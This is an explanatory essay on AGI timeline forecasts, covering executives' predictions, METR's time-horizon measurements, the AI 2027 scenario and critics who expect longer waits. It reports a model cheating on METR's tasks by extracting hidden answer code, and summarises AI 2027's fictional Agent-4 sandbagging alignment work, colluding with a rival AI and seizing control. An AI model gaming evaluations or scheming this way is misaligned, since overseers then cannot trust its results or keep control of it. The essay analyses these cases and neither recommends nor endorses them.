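Hassabis, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said AGI was five to ten years off (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). A few months later, at Stanford, he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". By August he was saying two to three years. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents.

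His definition may have changed too. At Davos in January, he said AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, as well as the physical skill of an athlete. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his later forecast was for human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. But he also proposed an "Einstein Test", so he probably still expects AGI to be capable of great originality. If so, he moved the late end of his forecast about seven years earlier in about seven months. Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI companies, prefers the January version.

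### Altman and OpenAI's research targets

Altman rarely gives a date for AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as quoted in Pulse Nigeria's *Sam Altman's predictions on how the world might change with AI* (2025). The interviewer who questioned Hassabis at Davos said that by the end of that year Altman was calling the term underdefined and wished everyone could agree that AGI had already gone by. Hassabis replied that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term.

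Altman has since moved from forecasting AGI to forecasting superintelligence. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said early forms of it might be a few years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold a large part of the world's intellectual capacity. Евроком's *Сам Алтман* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, adds that he wanted people to take the forecast seriously even if it was not exactly right. There is no agreed measure of the world's intellectual capacity, so it may be impossible to tell in 2029 whether the forecast was right.

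On 1 December 2026 Altman spoke at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, which sells OpenAI's models. He gave no date for AGI, but he expected progress to speed up again in 2027 and predicted that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of that year (Business Standard, 2026). He also said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) reports the same remark in different words.

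OpenAI's research targets are much easier to check. In October 2025, Altman announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities.

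The agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't disqualify the agents. But OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so the evidence supports saying only that the goal was met according to OpenAI. The 2028 goal is much harder if a true researcher must also decide which problems are worth working on.

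### The predictions that have fallen due

Amodei's most disputed forecast is about code. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. In October 2025, a month after the first deadline, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true of many teams but not uniformly.

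Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) drew on these statements and on conversations with Anthropic staff, and concluded that the forecast had probably failed. The answer depends on which code one counts, such as whether it includes only "merged" code, which programmers have added to a shared program.

| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in October 2025 |
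|---|---|
| All professional programming | Further from 90% than at Anthropic |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |

Most people would probably choose one of the first two readings. Under the second, Redwood Research expected the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, not three to six. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. But Anthropic's figure for merged code, published later in *When AI builds itself*, was only "over 80%" for May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei claimed only that AI was writing "most of the code" at major AI companies. So he was right about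 the direction but too early by at least several months.

The forecast also meant less for programmers than it seemed to. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Amodei had said in the same answer as his forecast that people would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. Fortune judges that he has generally been better at predicting what AI can do than what effects it will have.

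Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was wrong on any ordinary reading. Models by then contained more factual knowledge than any living person and could outperform most people at mathematics, but doing better at particular tasks does not make a system smarter overall. Three weeks after the deadline, Hassabis, who has a strong incentive to praise the technology, said existing systems were "nowhere near" matching everything people can do.

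It is less clear whether Altman's forecast about AI agents came true. In January 2025 he wrote that agents "may" start to "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce, as Pulse Nigeria reports. Programmers did start giving agents real work that year, and in June he was already treating this part of the forecast as fulfilled. The effect on companies' output was much harder to find outside software. Because he wrote "may", he could have claimed to be right whatever happened.

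Altman did better in June 2025, when he predicted that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*. He was right if even a few of the machine-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 are new and important. He also thought robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

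AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. As of September 2026, the site had marked four of its five settled forecasts as missed, including Amodei's on code, Musk's on AI smarter than any human and Altman's on agents. But five forecasts are too few to support a success rate of 20%, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Its author is anonymous, and the AI models that check the verdicts include Grok, which Musk's company makes.

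Todd found that the leaders as a group were too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, but by less than the others were too pessimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead happened in six to 18 months. He also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, in a forecast that Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

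Todd's rule is harder to apply to AGI. If the wait could be up to three times as long as leaders predict, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from August 2026 could become six to nine years, or 2032 to 2035. If leaders' predictions are late by a year at most, his forecast becomes 2029 or 2030 at the latest. Forecasts of a few months can't show which correction suits a forecast of several years, and Musk's five-year forecast from 2020 shows that longer ones can fail badly.

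### Inside knowledge and the incentive to sell

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI's staff had seen the model that wrote the October manuscripts while almost everyone else was judging AI by the models on sale. Early access should help leaders most with forecasts for the next year. It helps much less in predicting whether the trend will continue into the 2030s, because they haven't seen that decade's models either.

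They also have strong reasons to give early dates. AI companies spend enormous sums before they earn them back, and a chief executive who predicted AGI in 2050 would have trouble persuading investors to pay for this year's data centres. Early dates also help with recruitment, since researchers want to join the company that will build AGI and often take part of their pay in shares. Redwood Research's main complaint about Amodei was that he did not clearly admit a failed prediction when he had an incentive to imply success. The post's author took AI's dangers seriously, and gave a 20% chance that misaligned AI would take over the world within ten years.

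Company leaders can be sincere and still biased toward early timelines, because people who expected AGI to take a century did not found companies to build it.

Company leaders' spending is better evidence of what they believe than their predictions are. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if he thought AGI was so close. Amodei replied that if the company bought enough for the fastest growth he could imagine and revenue arrived even a year late, it could go bankrupt. His answer is consistent with sincerely believing that AGI has about even odds of arriving within one to three years.

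Several of these leaders also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Quartz argues that Amodei's January essay reads as a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. Companies can use such warnings to advertise how powerful their products are and to present themselves as responsible. But warnings also invite regulation, and some of these leaders gave them before they had anything to sell. Legg called AI his number one risk for this century in 2011, when DeepMind had no product. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

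This record makes it hard to believe that the warnings are only salesmanship, but it doesn't show that the leaders act on them. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that same month he registered his own AI company. In November 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, a group found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

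The warnings don't make the dates more reliable either. People trying to raise money and people trying to alarm a government both benefit from saying AGI is close. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. His motive may be admirable, but it pushes his forecasts toward earlier dates, as a sales pitch would.

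## AI 2027 and the trend in task length, 2025 to August 2026

METR tests models from competing AI companies on tasks it chose itself, so its results are harder to dismiss as salesmanship than a chief executive's forecast. These results became some of the most quoted evidence that AGI could be a few years away, and the AI Futures Project used them to help date the events in its scenario *AI 2027*.

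### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method, as described by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first set had 170, ranging from spotting which of four files is a shell script (three seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours) and beyond.
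2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it had no usable times, researchers estimated them.
3. Run each model about eight times on every task, with software marking each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, fit a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task.
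5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 4 is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a 12-minute task and 20% on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, or a fifth of its 50% horizon, a typical ratio for the models Kwa and colleagues tested.

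### From two seconds to sixteen hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
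| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. They were more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the horizons in the same direction.

In January METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks and new testing software. It more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The figures for GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 in the table come from this version. The estimated doubling times changed as follows:

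| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original results for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which makes the line between them steeper.

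Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks become harder for AI at a constant rate as they get longer. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so doubling times that include those years may overstate the pace of progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

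From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both beyond the easy stretch, the horizon doubled about 2.4 times in nine months, or once every four months or slightly less. The faster pace since 2024 was therefore probably real, but it may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new estimates, predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing. After that, companies can't keep increasing its share so quickly.

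### When the tasks ran out

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. By February 2026 the best models failed few of the tasks, and METR (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) pointed out that the estimate for Opus 4.6, shown as a dot on the chart, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

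In March METR (2026) corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter, and examined what else could distort them. Oddly, when METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's failures on a few very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks METR had published lowered the horizon to about seven hours.

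The human times are also rough. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, according to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The next attempt went worse. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR scores the cheating:

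| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it could no longer show this using the time horizon.

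### Extrapolating to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16 hours measured in March 2026. Seven doublings, a factor of 128, would be just enough to reach it.

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | If one takes 89 days | If one takes four months | If one takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | Mid-2026 | August 2026 | End of 2026 |
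| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

The dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in March was only 8 hours, every date moves later by one doubling, which is four or seven months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the horizon of one working year by 21 months. Requiring 80% reliability would add a little over two doublings if the 80% horizon stays about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The horizon would then reach a working year in spring 2029 with four-month doublings, or summer 2031 with seven-month doublings.

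In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected month-long tasks around mid-2029, so even the slow column is more than a year ahead of their central estimate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to the same 2,000 hours. It leaves out models with task lengths above 16 hours and describes its dates as an extrapolation rather than a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

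None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows how a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would behave. Checking would be slow because each person timed on such a task would need a year to finish it.

Even a correct measurement would describe only a certain kind of work. Most of METR's tasks are in programming, machine learning or computer security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. Models do worse on messier tasks, although Kwa and colleagues found that performance on these was improving at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used weaker data to estimate time horizons in other areas, such as self-driving and general computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons,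 so a model might manage a year's worth of programming but only an hour's work in some other job.

The human times also come from people new to the project. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than its maintainers did, and the AI agents' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held for long projects, a task that takes a contractor 2,000 hours would take an experienced employee 110 to 400 hours, or roughly three to ten weeks of work.

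The figure is also easy to misread. It measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an agent takes, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A model can complete some tasks well beyond its horizon. The model o3 had completed several tasks of more than four hours when its horizon was under two. A horizon therefore means more than having completed some tasks of that length, which is how Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the Mythos result. The 50% success rate applies across tasks, not to each one. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest, so running it again would not help an employer who wanted one of the tasks it always failed.

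### The scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a story of how AI might overtake people within three years. They based it on trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and feedback from more than a hundred people. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a less detailed scenario in 2021 that correctly foresaw American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. The new one follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which leads its rivals by a few months:

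1. **2025.** Companies sell AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. Specialised coding agents begin to change programming, and OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world.
2. **2026.** OpenBrain uses its agents to speed up its own research by about half. China's government gathers its AI companies into one national effort.
3. **Early 2027.** China steals OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder and runs many thousands of copies, with people mostly choosing what they should work on.
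4. **September 2027.** The next system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. Its copies make about a year's progress in a week, too fast for the staff to follow. Even so, the staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned.
5. **October 2027.** Somebody leaks the evidence to the press.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at research more consistently than honesty. It treats the company's rules as obstacles and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. The staff can't prove this, but when they disrupt Agent-4's thinking with random noise, it gets better at some alignment research, as if it had been putting effort into doing that work badly.

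China is only months behind when a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits at that decision.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. This successor is so useful and persuasive that people give it more and more control, and it makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. Robots build more robots, the economy booms and governments support people who lose their jobs. In 2030, once the machines no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

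In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to less capable systems that reason in readable English. From these it builds a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. The United States makes a deal with China, and robots and new medicines end poverty and most disease. People live comfortably on a basic income, though a small committee has held enormous power over the machines' goals.

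Both endings therefore start from the same technology, company and misaligned system, and a vote on whether to slow down determines whether the result is catastrophe or abundance. Avoiding catastrophe also required repairing the system within months, before China caught up, and AI 2027 can only assume that the repair would work. The race ending also includes several years of abundance before the killing starts, so people in 2029 could not have told from their prosperity which ending they were in.

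AI 2027 gives its two endings a similar number of pages, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't consider them equally likely. They wrote the catastrophic one first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

### 2027 was not the median

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and not their median, as many readers assumed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which the scenario predicts for early 2027, was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note about the misreading to the scenario's opening,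 and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project explained again that it had never been confident of 2027.

### Criticisms of the original model

AI 2027 used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until it reached the length expected of such a coder. The best-known criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal. He objected mainly to the assumption, used in a large share of the simulations, that each doubling of task length would take 10% less time than the one before.

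Under this assumption, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts. If the time horizon of today's models were a thousand times shorter, a target ten doublings away would be twenty doublings away, but reaching it would take only about ten months longer. With constant doubling times, it would take an extra 45 months. The forecast therefore depends little on measurements of how good AI is now. Titotal also argued that the historical data did not support such a curve.

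Lifland accepted several of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea that doubling times shrink. A person who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a year-long one, since both need much the same skills, so the later doublings should be easier. Kwa and colleagues make a related point, that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but they don't show that the bend starts now or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

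By August 2026 the authors were making part of the criticism themselves. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons: nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend. They also admit that their model had made very fast takeoffs look too likely because it left out the time needed to retrain an AI system after discovering a better algorithm.

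### Greenblatt's comparison

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose forecasts the project takes seriously, used the same METR data and reached later dates. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had thought AI might reach 8-hour horizons by summer 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI R&D by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

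He estimated that if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 170 days, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years, or mid-2029. He thought automating research engineering would take roughly another two years, because benchmark tasks are easier than the real job, and automating the rest of AI research another three to eighteen months. That puts the full automation of AI research at around 2032.

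Greenblatt named two main disagreements with Kokotajlo. He gave only a 10–15% chance that shrinking doubling times would make the trend twice as fast before AI reached that level, and estimated Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. He also expected a longer gap than Kokotajlo did between AI doing well on month-long benchmark tasks and replacing research engineers.

The next few results favoured the faster forecast. At Greenblatt's rate of 170 days per doubling, task length would have grown from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to about 7.5 hours by February 2026, when METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's interval for that model starts at 5 hours, so the result doesn't rule out his rate. It also has no bearing on the gap between benchmarks and real work, which accounts for about two years of his estimate.

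### How the authors' dates moved

From early 2026 the project's main milestone was the "automated coder", reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before AGI, so the two columns below are not interchangeable.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median, automated coder | Kokotajlo's median, AGI | Main reason for the change |
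|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | – |
| November 2025 | – | About 2030 | Progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | A new model gave AI less credit for speeding up research before coding was fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | METR's new tasks and newer models pointed to faster doubling |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | – | New methods gave similar early dates, and events were keeping fairly close to the scenario |

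In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount.

The August update relied less on METR's chart. It gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the authors extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates work out as follows:

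1. Uplift is now 2, so uplift minus 1 is 1.
2. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, so uplift minus 1 has to reach 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings.
4. At five months each, that is 21 months, or May 2028.

The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, which brings the date forward. But the current speedup is uncertain. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times, which may be too high. Starting from a speedup of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the simple forecast to about May 2029, and starting from 4 brings it forward to September 2027.

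The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. It gave Kokotajlo almost the same date as the uplift and time-horizon methods, which made him more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three methods, and the authors concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The three authors use the same model, but their forecasts for the automated coder are far apart:

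| August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He made a similar adjustment in 2025, when the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030, and he now thinks his own figure was better. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. The authors had not applied this assumption consistently before, so some of the change in their forecasts since April could come from clarifying what they were forecasting.

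### Grading the scenario

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

They thought the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but its account of mid-2026 was less so. China had not merged its AI companies or made acquiring computing power an overwhelming priority, although its best models seemed to be about as far behind as the scenario predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain was by then secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff, but they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was secure even against its own agents. Their largest numerical error was predicting that the public would rank AI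 as a more important issue, which had not happened in the survey they had chosen.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and some of the grades compare one of its estimates with another. For example, it has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the story begins, which makes progress on that measure look slower. Still, few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to grade, and a scenario that many readers considered absurdly fast in April 2025 proved only moderately too fast over the next sixteen months. The predicted dates for the most important events, from the superhuman coder onwards, had not yet arrived when the project revised its dates again on 10 November 2026.

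## The case for more than a decade

Even Lifland, who helped to write *AI 2027*, gives a 10% chance that the automated coder will arrive after 2070. Other forecasters think a wait of more than ten years is more likely than not. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between three and a hundred years from now. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 review of explosive growth, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI later still.

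These dates are late only by recent standards. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's point that before ChatGPT even a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years. People who still expect a long wait think that present systems lack something essential, that shortages of chips and data will slow progress, or that even a working AGI would spread slowly.

### What present systems may lack

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, doubts that today's methods lead to AGI. He said in Paris on 16 September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

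LeCun's main argument, as he explained it to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, is that an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. He thinks language models can't do this because they have no internal model of the world. He gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. People can predict that it will fall but not exactly which way, so a system that tries to predict every pixel of a video of it wastes effort on unpredictable details. He wants systems to learn a simplified description of a scene, make predictions within it, and plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal.

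He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about a byte a second, deliver roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in that time. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data in the form of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. But people blind from birth miss nearly all of this visual data and still learn to reason and plan. Many current models also learn from images and video, so an argument about training on text alone no longer applies well to them.

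Some of LeCun's earlier claims have held up poorly. In a 2022 podcast interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. In 2023 he argued that errors must build up as a model writes. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending the answer permanently off course, an answer of 1,000 words stays on course 37% of the time and one of 10,000 words almost never does. Models now reason at that length and still get hard mathematics right, because they correct many of their mistakes along the way.

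LeCun now makes an exception for code and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. This exception makes his argument fit the results of 2026 much better, but weakens it as a reason to expect AGI late. AI research is largely code and mathematics, so systems that are good only at these might help people find whatever is missing. LeCun discussed this kind of help in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), and said that AI would remain a tool for scientists for a long time, much like a staff of diligent research assistants.

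LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every field, once researchers have made a few conceptual breakthroughs. In October 2024 he thought this might take a decade or so, according to *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024). That would be about 2034, which is also Alexander's median for AGI. LeCun therefore disagrees with the AI companies more about the method than the date. He has a stake in the method, because his company, AMI Labs, is developing world models. Gamble's firm has invested in AMI Labs.

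LeCun would be wrong if a system built on a language model could plan well in unfamiliar physical settings, such as a stranger's workshop, without special training for each one. The dispute may not be settled that clearly, since companies could combine language models with world models and both sides could claim to have been right. Dropping the term AGI wouldn't settle it either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed concept because human intelligence isn't really general. But it proposes instead AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, a goal at least as demanding as AGI.

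### Reliability and learning on the job

Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable because they fail on cases unlike those in their training data. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that in 2029 AI would still fail at least three of five tasks: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning any published proof into a form that software can check. The machine-checked proofs of October 2026 suggest that AI is close to managing the last task, although Marcus's test also covers other people's proofs. Cooking looks like the task AI is most likely to fail. Newer results have already made Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast about mathematics out of date.

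METR's curve gives a rough idea of how long a demand for reliability could delay AI. With the typical slope of 0.86, a model's 99% time horizon is about 1/200 of its 50% horizon. A model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 16 hours would take nearly eight doublings, or about two and a half years if each doubling takes four months and four and a half years if each takes seven. The curve is least trustworthy at such high success rates, where a few faulty tasks can change it a lot. Still, these figures suggest a delay of years rather than decades, unless the trend stalls.

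Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving research, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away and that people should expect a "decade of agents" instead of a year of them. At Tesla he had found that improving reliability from 90% to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90%, and that reaching 99.9% took as much again. He also thought agents lacked continual learning. The numerical values that make up a model don't change as people use it, so an agent can keep notes on how an office works, which is a poor substitute for learning it as a new employee would.

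Karpathy soon changed his mind about part of this. He called agents "slop" that October, but two months later he described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. He was talking about programming, and a tool can be extremely useful to programmers without learning on the job, so his argument about continual learning could still be right.

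Ord extends this argument to superintelligence. He told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a superintelligence might be like a brilliant graduate who still has to start in an entry-level job. Senior people in a law firm have lived through conflicts, mistakes and business cycles, and no number of copies of an AI can experience a recession that hasn't happened yet. Ord thinks a superintelligence could take from six months to 20 years to become competent in senior jobs, depending on the job. But copies might be able to pool what they learn, in which case a thousand of them working in different offices for a month would gain more than eighty years of experience.

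Continual learning may also arrive fairly soon. Patel, who thinks it is a major obstacle, gives a median forecast of 2032 for AI that can learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. 80,000 Hours describes early tests of messy work, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If one of these managers kept improving for a year without being retrained, that would be strong evidence that the obstacle had been overcome.

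### Running short of chips, power and data

Even if AGI needs no new ideas, progress could slow because companies can't keep increasing the money and chips they put into it. Ord points out that computing power for AI grew quickly partly because companies increased spending and redirected existing chip production towards AI. Neither can continue indefinitely, and new chip factories take years to build. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

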